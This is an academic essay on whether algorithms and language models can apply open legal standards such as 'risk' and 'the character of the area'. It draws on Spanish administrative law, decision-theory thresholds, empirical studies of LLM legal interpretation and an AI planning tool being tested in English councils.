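In *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos*, Boix Palop (2026) argues that an algorithm which determines administrative decisions in advance is, in substance, a regulation. He thinks authorities should therefore have to publish it and adopt it with safeguards comparable to those for a decree. The Valencia law professor first made this argument in 2020 and restates it after a Supreme Court judgment on access to the source code of BOSCO, a Spanish benefits program. He takes from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen the idea that a norm is whatever prescribes or authorises conduct, regardless of its grammatical form, so he considers a program that fixes the premises and consequences of decisions to have the same function as a regulation. Without the safeguards, he warns, authorities will have a "back door" for changes that they could not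 make openly.

Boix Palop admits that most Spanish scholars have so far rejected the thesis. By his account, Huergo Lora thinks the better comparison is with individual administrative acts. The earlier test of whether the decision needs to mention the software suggests another objection, which is that a program that only checks a 3-metre limit prescribes nothing new. A mistake in the program would produce a batch of unlawful decisions, and it would be odd to call that mistake a regulation.

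Fettering leads to a more serious objection: classifying the software as a regulation would make it more rigid, although the classification is meant to protect citizens from rigid software. In Spanish law, an authority may not depart from a regulation in an individual case, even if it made the regulation itself. If the dormer software were a regulation, its threshold would bind the officer, who could not make an exception for the family with the disabled child.

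This need not defeat the thesis, because Boix Palop wants the safeguards adapted to the technology, not copied exactly. One possible adaptation is an English policy of the *British Oxygen* kind, which the authority publishes and normally follows, but it must listen to arguments for an exception. That seems the right treatment for the 25 per cent figure. If the council had put the figure in a planning policy, residents could have objected before it took effect, and they should not lose that chance because a programmer put it in code. Ordinary review of the decisions is enough for code that only repeats a limit from the statute.

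The comparison with regulations is weaker for systems that learn from data. A regulation has a text whose meaning lawyers can argue about. Boix Palop concedes that with machine learning, even the programmers may not be able to predict a particular result from the code. He therefore asks for disclosure of the training data and all available technical parameters as well as the code. That would help outsiders find errors and biases, but it would not give them a written definition of what the system treats as harm.

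### What a prediction can establish

Huergo Lora compares a predictive model to a police photofit, built from the features that were more common in past cases where the predicted event happened. He mainly argues that such a model can help with one type of indeterminate concept but not another.

If a statute lets an authority act when there is a "risk", he sees no objection to using a model as evidence of that risk. Spanish procedural law lets authorities prove relevant facts by any legally admissible means, and has no closed list of approved technologies. A model could likewise help show that a merger would reduce competition. But if the statute requires proof of a fact, such as a landlord letting a flat without a licence, an 85 per cent probability is not enough. Inspectors can use the model to decide where to look, but the final decision must rest on what they find.

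A model also cannot choose between competing interests. Huergo Lora gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. One Spanish region restricted bars and restaurants to reduce infections. Another left opening hours and capacity unrestricted because it considered the risk acceptable, expected infections to happen elsewhere anyway and thought an economic standstill would be just as harmful. A model could estimate the infections and lost income under each policy, but it could not decide how many infections were worth a month of open restaurants. Software can calculate how to achieve an aim, such as minimising contagion above all else, only after somebody has chosen it. He considers this limit structural and thinks no change in the law could remove it.

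Many lawyers distrust even the first use because complex models are "black boxes", meaning that nobody can trace every step from the inputs to the answer. Huergo Lora replies that weather forecasts and opinion polls have error margins too, as does the expert evidence on which authorities and courts already rely. In a dispute over building work or medical negligence, the experts contradict each other, and a layperson has to choose between them after a short hearing. The more eloquent expert may win with the weaker case. Huergo Lora compares the outcome to that of a battle or a sports match, and the complaints about models are much less convincing by comparison.

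His practical rule is to exclude a model's evidence when its margin of error could affect the decision. A 10 per cent error rate is acceptable in a forecast that tells people whether to carry an umbrella, since the worst result is getting wet or carrying one needlessly. It may also be acceptable for choosing whom to inspect, because an inspection is not a penalty. It is unacceptable when the authority is issuing a decision with legal effects and the case is close enough for the error to change the outcome.

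The comparison with experts seems fair on accuracy but less convincing on the chance to challenge a result. A party can question the other side's expert and hire another, but a homeowner can rarely commission a second model trained on the same data. In Idaho, a system calculated benefits budgets for disabled adults, and a class action by people whose budgets had dropped revealed strange figures. Smuha reports that a record of "other neurological impairment(s)" lowered one type of budget by $8,095, and a high need for help with eating lowered it by $5,715. The likely cause was that several inputs overlapped, so the statistics could not separate their effects. Secrecy can hide errors even in a simple system. In this one, each input added or subtracted a fixed amount, and anyone with access to the list could see that greater need was reducing people's support.

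The practical rule also restricts models more than it first appears to. The cases in which a margin of error could change the outcome are the doubtful ones, in the halo of the concept. If officials may use a model only when its error cannot matter, it will mostly confirm what they could already see in the clear cases. That may save them a lot of time, but it will rarely settle what "risk" means.

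### The value choice inside "risk"

Suppose a model estimates a 20 per cent chance that a proposed wind turbine would kill red kites, and everyone accepts the estimate. The authority still does not know whether 20 per cent is enough to refuse the permit.

Decision theory offers a way to find out. Call the cost of a false alarm *F*, which here is the cost of refusing a turbine that would have killed no kites. Call the cost of a miss *M*, the cost of permitting one that does kill them. If the probability of harm is *p*, permitting the turbine has an expected cost of *p·M*, and refusing it has an expected cost of *(1 − p)·F*. Refusal is the better choice when

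*p·M > (1 − p)·F*, that is, when *p > F / (F + M)*.

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is compared with the other.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Refuse when the risk exceeds | Decision at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 90% | Permit |
| Equal | 50% | Permit |
| Three times | 25% | Permit |
| Nine times | 10% | Refuse |

Two authorities could use the same model and data and still reach opposite decisions, because one considers a dead kite three times as bad as a lost turbine and the other considers it nine times as bad. Counting dead birds cannot show which is right. This is the same kind of disagreement as the one between the two Spanish regions, but here it concerns the meaning of "risk", the part of the rule that was supposed to need only an estimate.

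The formula simplifies by assuming that correct decisions cause no loss, that the authority can only permit or refuse, and that one scale can measure both birds and electricity. In practice, an authority might permit the turbine on condition that it stops during the breeding season. More options would mean more thresholds, but each would still depend on comparing losses.

The relative harm of each kind of error also explains why Huergo Lora is stricter about final decisions than about inspections. If missing an offence is 19 times as bad as inspecting needlessly, an inspection is worthwhile when the probability of an offence is above 5 per cent. If punishing an innocent person is 19 times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold for a penalty is 95 per cent. These figures are invented, but most people would set a higher threshold for penalties than for inspections.

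Legislators sometimes indicate which mistake is worse without giving a number. The German nuclear statute requires every necessary precaution, which implies that missing a danger is far worse than adding an unnecessary safeguard, and so that the threshold is very low. If a statute gives no indication, someone else has to choose the threshold. Common software for sorting cases into two groups uses 50 per cent by default, which treats both mistakes as equally bad. An authority that keeps this default has made a value choice, perhaps without anyone knowing.

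The distinction between probabilistic and evaluative concepts therefore applies to the estimate but not to the whole concept. This is only a limited objection to Huergo Lora, who accepts that people must choose the aim before software can calculate. But it means that an authority using a model for "risk" should state its threshold and give reasons for it, as it would for any other exercise of judgement.

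### Choosing what to predict

Someone has to decide what the model will estimate before a threshold can be set. To study deaths at wind turbines, researchers might count the carcasses that searchers find. But foxes carry some away, and those at unsearched sites are never counted. A model trained on the count predicts discovered deaths, so it may rate a turbine as safe because few people search near it.

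The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in an asylum case that did not involve algorithms. The law protects people who face a "serious and individual threat" from indiscriminate violence in an armed conflict. An authority had rejected an application based on one figure, the number of casualties in the region divided by its population. According to Smuha, the Court warned that relying on such a quantitative criterion could reduce the protection that people need, and the authority should have assessed the circumstances as a whole. The ratio gives an average risk for everyone in the region, so it may badly understate the threat to a person who lives next to a barracks.

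Huergo Lora expects courts to examine this choice. He writes that when an authority relies on a model to justify a decision, judges must check that the model worked properly and that what it was set to look for adequately translates the legal concept. The requirement is sensible, and a court could probably apply it for the kites, using evidence about foxes and search patterns.

Prediction is much harder to apply to the dormer. A model could predict whether officers would refuse permission, whether neighbours would object, or whether an inspector would overturn a refusal on appeal. These predictions would differ in a street of tolerant neighbours and strict officers, and none of them estimates harm to the character of the area. A model that predicts refusals measures consistency with earlier officers, however outdated their views. A council might still find such a model useful for spotting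 an officer who refuses far more dormers than colleagues do, but it could not cite the prediction as proof that this dormer would spoil the roofline.

### Can the wording show what to automate?

Krištofík proposes a simpler guide. If open terms are there to call for a human value judgement, we should keep automated decisions out of areas where a statute uses them. The exception is language that looks open but comes with a definite function. A statute might not state how much tax a particular person owes, for example, but it provides a formula for turning taxable income into tax payable, which a person or a machine can apply.

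The proposal concerns binding decisions in which no person can reinterpret the term, so it does not forbid recommendation tools outright. But Krištofík worries that officials may approve a tool's recommendations without scrutiny, which could make a system more automated in practice than on paper.

One difficulty is that the proposal, read strictly, would leave little to automate except arithmetic, because every general word has open texture, even "vehicle". Krištofík avoids this by adding that the guide works only if the legislator used the open term purposefully. But then someone has to find out whether the legislators wanted a value judgement, saved themselves some drafting or failed to agree. They can't tell from the wording, because legislators could write "no unreasonable harm" for any of these reasons.

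The proposal rests on the work of Waldron, who linked value judgements to only one type of indeterminacy, contested concepts such as "democracy". Krištofík extends this link to all borderline cases, using the philosopher Stephen Schiffer's argument that people can resolve such cases only by what they already hold to be correct. Even if that is true of borderline cases, it isn't true of clear ones. The statute's wording is equally open for the invisible rooflight and the ordinary front dormer, but only the dormer requires a difficult judgement. A guide based on the statute's words cannot distinguish the two applications.

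The guide can also miss the judgement needed to apply rules whose wording looks precise. Somebody has to settle what counts as taxable income before the tax formula works, and that may mean deciding whether a trip to Lisbon was for business or pleasure. Huergo Lora observes that in fields such as social security the real problem is often classifying the facts. Similarly, Arias and colleagues point out that a Spanish council has no discretion to refuse a planning licence if the project meets all the requirements, but checking whether it does can take complex legal interpretation.

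Uri Schild and John Zeleznikow instead classify tasks by their structure, in a scheme that Arias and colleagues use to place their own system. The criteria are whether all the relevant factors are known, whether the law fixes how to combine them, and whether the answer is a yes or no or a point on a scale. Taking away a driver's licence for exceeding a blood alcohol limit is easy to automate on all three counts. With "dangerous driving", nobody can list the relevant factors in advance. School admissions fall in between, because the factors are known but the rules do not completely fix how they combine. The dormer belongs with dangerous driving, since the next applicant may propose mirrored solar film. The scheme predicts the difficulty of automation better than the wording does, but it does not address whether automation would be legitimate.

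Krištofík's guide is more useful as a warning than as a boundary. Before buying software to apply an open term, an authority has reason to ask what judgement the legislator left to it. For "risk", a model may be able to supply the estimate while officials set and defend the threshold. For "the character of the area", software can measure roofs and find earlier decisions, but an officer has to decide what counts as harm.

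The proposal also advises lawmakers to replace open terms that serve no real purpose with precise words or a formula. A council could do this by voting for a numerical limit on ordinary rear dormers, and software could then check plans against that limit.

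## Asking a language model what a standard means

Programmed rules fail on the mirrored roof because nobody anticipated it. A language model needs no list of conditions, so it can write about the mirrored roof as easily as about an ordinary dormer, and its answer will usually sound like an experienced officer's. But it is much harder to find out where its reading of "character" came from.

### How a model arrives at a reading

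A language model processes text as tokens, most of which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

An officer might describe the front dormer to a model and ask whether it would harm the character of the area, yes or no. The model might give "yes" a probability of 0.62 and "no" 0.35. If the software always picks the most likely word, the officer gets "yes" every time. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, about one answer in three is "no". The 0.62 measures only how likely the word "yes" is to follow that text, not the share of residents who would see harm.

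The probabilities come partly from the training text and partly from later training on examples of good answers, which developers call instruction tuning. Instruction tuning can completely change a model's reading. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked models whether an insurance policy covered the loss in 138 short scenarios. One version of Meta's Llama model answered "covered" in 80 of them before instruction tuning and in none afterwards. A larger version gave that answer in 28 scenarios before tuning and 59 afterwards.

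A model's answer also depends on the documents supplied with the question. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Chinese criminal law, which usually punishes theft more severely if it happens in a "dwelling". A man went to a prostitute's house, had sex with her and then stole from her. Given only the statute and the facts, a model answered that the house was a dwelling. When the researchers added a summary of how courts had applied the word, the same model answered that it was not, because the house was used mainly for business and the man had entered by agreement. The court had also decided that the house was not a dwelling.

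A dictionary also reflects its editors' choices, but they made those choices before the dispute, and both sides can read the same entry. It tends to list several senses, so the judge still has to pick one and apply it. A model can list the senses, pick one and apply it in a single answer, and the other side may get a different answer by rewording the question.

### The trampoline and the dog

In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit considered whether a contractor who installed an in-ground trampoline had been "landscaping", as his insurance policy required for coverage. American judges often ask how ordinary speakers would understand a disputed word. Newsom put the question to ChatGPT, which answered that installing the trampoline could count. In a later case, the parties disagreed over whether someone threatened with a gun had been "physically restrained",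 and he asked about that phrase too. According to United Policyholders' *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty*, the same prompt gave slightly different answers when entered twice. Newsom described these experiments in concurring opinions, which set out one judge's views and do not bind other courts.

Judge Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals used a model differently in a 2025 animal-cruelty case. To test claims about common knowledge, he asked it whether leaving a dog in a car for more than an hour in 98°F heat (about 37°C) would harm the dog. A vet could check that answer, and a survey of English speakers could check the answer about landscaping. Neither could confirm an answer about harm to a street's character, because that requires a value judgement.

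Newsom's main argument for using models is that their training data, which run "from the highest-minded to the lowest", cover far more everyday usage than any judge has read. Supporters add that models are more consistent than a judge who can choose among dictionaries, and that they cost very little to use. Newsom was more cautious in his second opinion, where he gave models a supporting role alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools. But *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty* (Bruno and Sarwar, 2026) also quotes the judge's view that "it would be myopic to ignore them".

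Surveying real people is also cheap, which weakens the argument from cost. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, surveyed 500 people online about 25 legal quantities. They paid $12.57 an hour, and the average participant needed less than seven minutes, so the survey cost about $1.40 a person, or $700 in total before the platform's fees. A court could afford that for an important case, but a council could not run a survey for every decision about a dormer.

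The argument from accuracy has better support. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested whether models reproduce patterns from earlier studies of lay people. Those studies found, for example, that lay people care more about social norms than about economics when they judge negligence, and that they read contracts formally. The models got the direction of these effects right but often exaggerated or understated their size. In a study by Eric Martínez, reported by Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of lay people on 78 per cent of disputes taken from real American cases. Martínez concluded that models can track popular consensus at least as well as courts do. Courts are the right comparison because judges also make mistakes when they guess at ordinary meaning.

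### Testing models against people

*Prompting from the bench* reports the largest test of whether such answers are stable. Its 138 scenarios come from an earlier study in which more than 1,300 Americans judged whether an insurance policy covered a loss, with about 30 answers per scenario. The researchers put each scenario to 15 models in nine wordings. Some wordings reversed the order of "yes" and "no", some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and others offered two options marked A and B.

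Fifteen models were each given 138 scenarios, with the question worded nine ways. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both answers at least once across the nine wordings. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the simplest question. For the largest Llama model, changing the question from "do you agree that John is covered?" to "do you agree that John is not covered?" shifted the share of "covered" judgments by more than 40 percentage points. Lawyers could exploit this by rewording the prompt until they got the answer they wanted.

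The figure of 2,061 is a harsh measure, though. One different answer among the nine wordings counts as inconsistency, and one wording asks whether the model *disagrees* that John is *not* covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. But the awkward questions are only part of the problem, since the models were unanimous in only a third of cases even without the four most disruptive wordings.

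GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. With a cut-off chosen afterwards to fit the human data, its probabilities matched the majority in 83 per cent of scenarios. Answering "covered" every time would have matched 61 per cent. In one mismatch, a sculptor filled a bathtub with paint and the tub cracked. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". Only 17 per cent of people thought the policy covered the paint, but GPT-4's probabilities strongly favoured "covered".

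Some of the other misses may be due to sampling error in the survey, since no model can reliably match a majority that would change with another sample. If 60 per cent of the population would answer "covered", a random sample of 30 people will show a majority for "not covered" about one time in ten.

Many of these results are now out of date. Most of the 15 models were small, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little later training to test Newsom's assumption that a huge amount of text is enough. They also report a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, in which GPT-5 with its reasoning mode on was fairly robust to changes in wording, but its answers still did not track human opinion well.

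Patel and colleagues tested 26 models from six companies in 2026, and their results suggest that even stable answers may not reflect how much people disagree. They asked for "reasonable" quantities, such as the number of hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Each model answered every question 20 times. About half of the 500 people in the study answered the same questions, while the rest gave ideal quantities. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but their spread differed significantly from that of people's answers on 20 of the 25 questions and was usually much smaller. Most models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice. At least half of all model answers put a reasonable fee for a demonstration permit at exactly $50, while half of the people gave a fee at least $75 away from the human median.

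The middle answers differed as well, often in favour of the government or companies.

| Reasonable quantity | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
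| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Bias may not be the whole explanation. Federal immigration law sets a removal period of 90 days, and several American states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. The models may have repeated rules that most of the people surveyed had never heard of. If so, their answers reflected more law than the public knew, but they still gave a rule when asked what is reasonable. The models were also given no facts and told not to reason, so a model with a full case file might do better.

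*Prompting from the bench* and the 2026 survey use ordinary people as the benchmark, whereas *Judge AI* (2026) compares GPT with judges and students who had decided the same criminal appeal. GPT mentioned precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations, compared with 61 per cent for the judges and 63 per cent for the students. It never mentioned policy (the purposes or consequences of the rule), while 16 per cent of the judges and 63 per cent of the students did. Newer models in the study were still formalist. Formalism may suit a case with a clear precedent, but applying a standard such as "no unreasonable harm" requires weighing purposes and consequences.

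### Readings built from past decisions

Luo and colleagues tried to solve a different problem, the time it takes lawyers to read enough cases to explain a vague term. They chose 16 vague concepts from Chinese law. Their system searches published judgments for each concept, keeps those in which the court gave detailed reasons, and extracts the reasons. A language model then turns these reasons into an explanation with examples of when the concept applied and when it did not. The 16 explanations drew on 2,642 cases.

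To test the explanations, the researchers gave each one to a model with the facts of a new case and asked whether the concept applied. The model was right 75.0 per cent of the time with the system's explanations, 72.1 per cent with ones written by legal professionals and 71.4 per cent with none. Always answering "yes" would have scored about 67 per cent, since the concept applied in about two thirds of the test cases. Macro-F1, a score that counts both false alarms and misses and weights each concept equally, rose from 61.4 without an explanation to 70.9 with the system's. GPT-4o then compared the model's reasons with the court's on a ten-point scale, and the average rose from 5.7 to 5.9.

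Two legal experts rated the explanations. They gave the system's texts 7.2 out of 10 overall and the professionals' texts 7.0, mainly because they found the system's easier to read and more comprehensive. They rated the professionals' texts higher for accuracy, at 7.7 against 7.2.

All the automatic measures test agreement with earlier courts. They can show that the system summarises case law well, which would help an officer who has no time to read 165 decisions, but not that a reading is right where social views have changed. Even a system that scored 100 per cent would be open to the freezing argument. The summary also depends on which cases the system is given. In the Chinese database, cases in which the concept applied outnumbered the others by more than ten to one, probably because prosecutors bring only strong cases. The researchers therefore used a balanced sample, which was sensible,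 but a different sample could have produced a different reading.

In a planning dispute, the applicant would supply many of the documents. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that legal models have trouble telling useful citations from misleading ones, and that superficial formatting affects their answers. Larger models were worse in this respect. A developer's statement full of confident references to old decisions could therefore influence a model more than a neighbour's handwritten letter.

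### When a good answer closes an open question

Most of the criticism so far concerns mistakes, but *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a harm that can occur even when the model makes none. The paper uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model is given a term with several legitimate interpretations and returns only one, bypassing the ways people normally argue about meaning.

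They use the trampoline example to distinguish this problem from error. Asking a model whether the trampoline is landscaping assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. The experiments on wording and human agreement test only the second assumption. If "landscaping" can reasonably mean either improving how the land looks or changing the land in any way, there is no single correct answer. A judge would compare those meanings and give public reasons for choosing one, which later courts could criticise or distinguish, whereas the model's "yes" makes the choice look like a fact about English.

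Perfect accuracy in predicting the majority view can make disagreement among officers harder to see. Suppose that 55 per cent of a council's officers would find that an ordinary front dormer harms the street, and 45 per cent would not. If 20 similar applications were assigned to officers at random, the officers would refuse about 11 and permit about 9. A model that always predicts the majority view would refuse all 20. Its accuracy against that view would be 100 per cent, but its reports would not show that nearly half the officers disagreed.

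Defenders of the model can reasonably reply that the 11 refused families lost because of which officer opened the file, and that the law is supposed to treat like cases alike. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) defends models partly by citing research on unwanted variation in the judgements of professionals, including judges. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that people and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time, and that this is often useful.

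The reply justifies having a common answer, but not letting a model choose it unnoticed. If officers split 11 to 9, somebody will eventually see the inconsistency and ask the council for a policy, which residents can then argue about. If all twenty issue the same refusal, nobody has a reason to ask for one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that one model can answer the same question for a huge number of users, that people tend to treat its polished prose as final, and that its answers usually lack an identifiable author and a route of appeal. A council can restore both by making an officer sign the decision, but this is little help if the officer never saw the other reading.

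For the same reason, agreement between models is poor evidence that a question has one answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which several models applied broad principles from a document that the AI company Anthropic wrote to guide its models. The models disagreed in 85 per cent of scenarios about what benefits humanity. The experimenters wanted to refine the principles until the models agreed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign that the principle leaves a real moral choice open, and they would have worried more if all the models had agreed.

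### Showing more than one reading

The most direct remedy is to make the model return several readings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest listing them side by side, with brief reasons and an account of where they differ. For the dormer, one reading of "character" might concern the unbroken line of roofs and another the mix of old and new houses. A drafting tool like the one English councils are testing could show the officer both. This would probably help, especially in a busy office where nobody would otherwise think of the second reading. But the model still selects the readings, and it can leave out one that a neighbour would have raised.

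A system could also look for borderline cases automatically. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a method for moderating online content in which a model checks each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the answers differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy. Because the method relies on the model giving inconsistent answers, it may stop working as models improve. A model like GPT-5 might give the same answer to every paraphrase even when people are evenly divided, and then no case would reach a person.

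*Generative Gap Filling* argues that legal actors can measure a model's uncertainty and decide when to be sceptical. That uncertainty is easy to measure but may not match disagreement among people. Purushothama and colleagues warn against treating token probabilities as confidence, and an earlier study of the same insurance scenarios found that a model overestimated how much people agreed. Showing the model a few examples reduced that error. A council could similarly show the model residents' answers about 50 real dormers and check how well it predicts their split on another 50.

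Replacing one model with a panel may not help much. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared groups of models with the human groups whose discussions they replayed and found that the models overstated consensus. The task had correct answers, so the finding may not carry over to value judgements. But the 2026 survey of reasonable quantities also found similar answers from different companies' models, and models that learned from much the same text do not provide independent opinions. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, warn against replacing people with reasoning models when disagreement matters.

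### Checking the structure of the argument

Another proposal, *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), adapts a method from mathematics in which a language model can suggest the steps of a proof and a small, separate program checks each one. In law, the model would translate legal texts into a formal language, and a checking program would accept or reject the translation. The model would then explain the result in ordinary words.

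The approach is promising for rules that a computer can calculate. A checker can prove that a program for German procedural deadlines never puts a deadline before the event that triggers it. Catala, the programming language that Heydari and Leowald build on, has helped find an error in the software that calculates French family benefits. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) combines language models with a logic program that can refuse to answer, and estimates that running such a system could cost less than a fifth of what the average American pays to file taxes.

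Heydari and Leowald promise less for open standards, using the American constitutional test for whether an activity affects trade between states enough for Congress to regulate it. The test has five factors, including whether the activity is economic. The checker requires the model to mark each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and to give a reason. It rejects an argument that skips a factor, takes the factors in the wrong order or contradicts itself. The language model still decides whether the activity is economic, and Heydari and Leowald say the checker cannot guarantee that the answer is correct.

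A council could write a similar checklist for dormers, covering the line of the roofs, the materials, the windows below and the view from the street. One report might mark the roofline as badly harmed and recommend refusal, while another marks it as barely affected and recommends permission. The checker would pass both if they covered all four points and drew valid conclusions, so it would not determine which recommendation to follow. Both reports would still be better than one that omitted the materials, and the checklist would show officers exactly where to disagree.

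Heydari and Leowald reply that precedent gradually leaves less of the law open. In an example they take from the philosopher John Horty, a court decides that a moped is a vehicle in the park because its dangerous speed matters more than its recreational use. A motorised scooter raises the same two reasons, so the earlier ranking settles that case too. The ranking does not cover an ambulance, because no court has yet weighed an emergency against speed. As courts decide more cases, fewer such gaps remain and the checker can handle more.

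That works for terms whose meaning should settle, but it is less convincing for standards that legislators left open so that their meaning could change. An English court, for example, had to abandon its own earlier ranking before an unmarried partner could count as "family". The process also relies on people to make the new decisions. If a language model supplied the ranking for the ambulance and later systems treated it as precedent, the question would be settled without a court considering it.

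The written argument also may not show what produced the answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests whether a model's verdict depends on the legal authorities it names by changing them and checking whether the verdict changes. On one set of cases, the verdict changed only 43 to 50 per cent of the time. A model trained specifically for legal reasoning did no better overall than general-purpose ones. An officer therefore cannot rely on the stated reasons to predict how the tool will treat the next dormer, even if a formal checker confirms that the conclusion follows from them and the conclusion is lawful.

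Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that the translation into formal language may encode the wrong rule, and that they have not yet compared their design with ordinary legal AI. The reasons for their proposal are sound, but nobody yet knows how well it works.

### What better models would change

More capable models already make some of these errors less often, as the GPT-5 results on wording show. Better training data could also bring models closer to human opinion. There is less reason to expect the influence of official-looking sources to disappear by itself, since it grew with model size.

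Even if a model could predict every resident's answer exactly, the council would still have choices to make. Suppose 55 per cent of the town but only 40 per cent of the street thought a fifth front dormer harmful. The council would have to choose between the street's view and the town's, and decide whether 55 per cent is enough to refuse a family permission to build. It would also have to decide whether the statutory standard depends on public opinion at all. Patel and colleagues point out that some legal uses of "reasonable", such as the American ban on unreasonable restraints of trade, are not meant to follow lay views closely.

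A very capable model could also argue well about these choices, perhaps better than the officer, but it could argue equally well for the street and for the town, so the quality of its argument would not settle which one the council should adopt. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) compares models with surveys and searches of large text collections, which courts also use as evidence of meaning. In trademark cases, judges ask who took part in a survey and what the questions were, then decide how much the result should count, rather than letting the survey decide the case by itself.

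More capable models could help most by getting better at recognising open questions. A good model might tell the officer that the dormer is a borderline case and that the answer depends on whether the roofline or the mix of houses matters more. Developers would have to train models to do this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that current training tends to penalise hedging and reward one confident interpretation. An office that asks only for "harm: yes or no" also gives the model no way to report that a case is borderline.

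## Judgement in urban planning, and the AI tool tested in English councils

Since May 2026, planning officers in three English councils have been testing an AI tool that assesses applications to extend or alter a home, for example by adding a loft extension with a front dormer, and recommends a decision on each. Officers still make the decisions, and the government describes the tool's work as administrative. How accurate that description is depends on what an English planning decision involves.

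### From the application to the decision

A homeowner who wants a front dormer sends the council drawings, a form and a fee. Staff check that nothing is missing, a step planners call validation. The council then tells the neighbours, who normally have 21 days to comment. It must sometimes also consult a specialist body such as Historic England. A planning officer usually visits the street, reads the comments and writes a report.

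The officer starts from the development plan, which contains the council's adopted policies and any neighbourhood plan. By statute, the decision must follow that plan unless "material considerations" indicate otherwise. As Ruiz-Tagle points out, the planning Acts don't define that phrase or give criteria for it. National policy, the effect on a neighbour's light and an earlier permission next door can all be material, but a neighbour's fear of a lower house price normally can't be.

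The policies are full of open terms. A typical policy allows an extension if it respects the character of the area, protects the neighbours' amenity and shows good design. Amenity means how pleasant a place is to live in, including its light, privacy and outlook. An officer can calculate how much daylight a kitchen window would lose, but still has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

Either an officer with delegated powers or a committee of elected councillors decides each application. An applicant who is refused can appeal to the Secretary of State, but in practice an inspector from the national Planning Inspectorate decides the appeal. A new National Scheme of Delegation, in force since 31 October 2026, moves more decisions from councillors to officers. Rush (2026), in *Planning change 'democracy loss'*, reports from Lincolnshire that critics see an erosion of democracy. According to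 Eichler (2026), in *LGA urges earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns*, the Local Government Association wants the government to review the rules a year earlier than planned. The scheme covers loft conversions, so an officer alone will decide even more often whether a dormer harms the street.

### Why it matters that this is judgement

English courts treat the officer's decision as an exercise of judgement, not a free choice among lawful outcomes. Ruiz-Tagle cites a Court of Appeal ruling that the statute *requires* an authority to exercise its planning judgement when it determines an application. One example is a limestone quarry in the Green Belt, the protected land around some English cities. National policy allowed the quarry to expand if this preserved the "openness" of the land. The officer noted that the quarry already existed, that the extension was temporary and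 that the operator would restore the site, and concluded that the extension would not materially harm the land's openness.

Another officer might have given the temporary scar more weight. The courts leave that to the authority, and one judge called this principle "more firmly settled than any other" in planning law. Ruiz-Tagle prefers to call this expert judgement rather than free choice, because the courts still examine the reasoning behind the decision. In a case about housing near Ashdown Forest, for example, an inspector granted permission but "said nothing" about the council's evidence on managing the heathland. The Court of Appeal wanted a reasoned conclusion showing that the inspector had understood this evidence and had a reason for preferring the developer's. It did not insist that the inspector accept the council's evidence.

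The distinction matters for a recommendation tool because, if the law requires an officer to reason from the evidence to a conclusion, a tool that supplies the conclusion and the reasons can replace that reasoning, even when the officer would have reached the same result. If officers simply chose among lawful outcomes, software that suggested one of them would do little harm. Ruiz-Tagle quotes a judge who said that a decision can be overturned because of "the effective surrender of the body's independent judgment". The phrase describes the worry about recommendation tools well, although the case was about bias and had nothing to do with software.

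Some of the reasoning also depends on knowledge that is hard to record in a file. One policy in Cornwall supported building on land "immediately adjoining" a settlement. An objector argued that a road, Trevarrian Hill, was the edge of the village, so a site across the road did not adjoin the village. A map could not settle whether the road was the edge. The judge treated the question as a matter of local knowledge, because the edges of settlements move over time.

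Ruiz-Tagle's account is more convincing on how officers should decide than on how far their expertise settles the answer, because two experts can still disagree about a fifth dormer. Ruiz-Tagle also notes that the courts assume planning authorities have a firm grasp of planning law and policy, and that this assumption remains untested. A fair test of the tool would compare it with real officers on a busy day rather than with the ideal decision-maker described in the judgments.

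### What the tool does with an application

The government announced the tool as Augmented Planning Decisions. Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British AI company Faculty are developing it with the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) and the Incubator for AI, a government software team. The tool runs on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. In *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system*, Maltby and Leow (2026) describe it as a team of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

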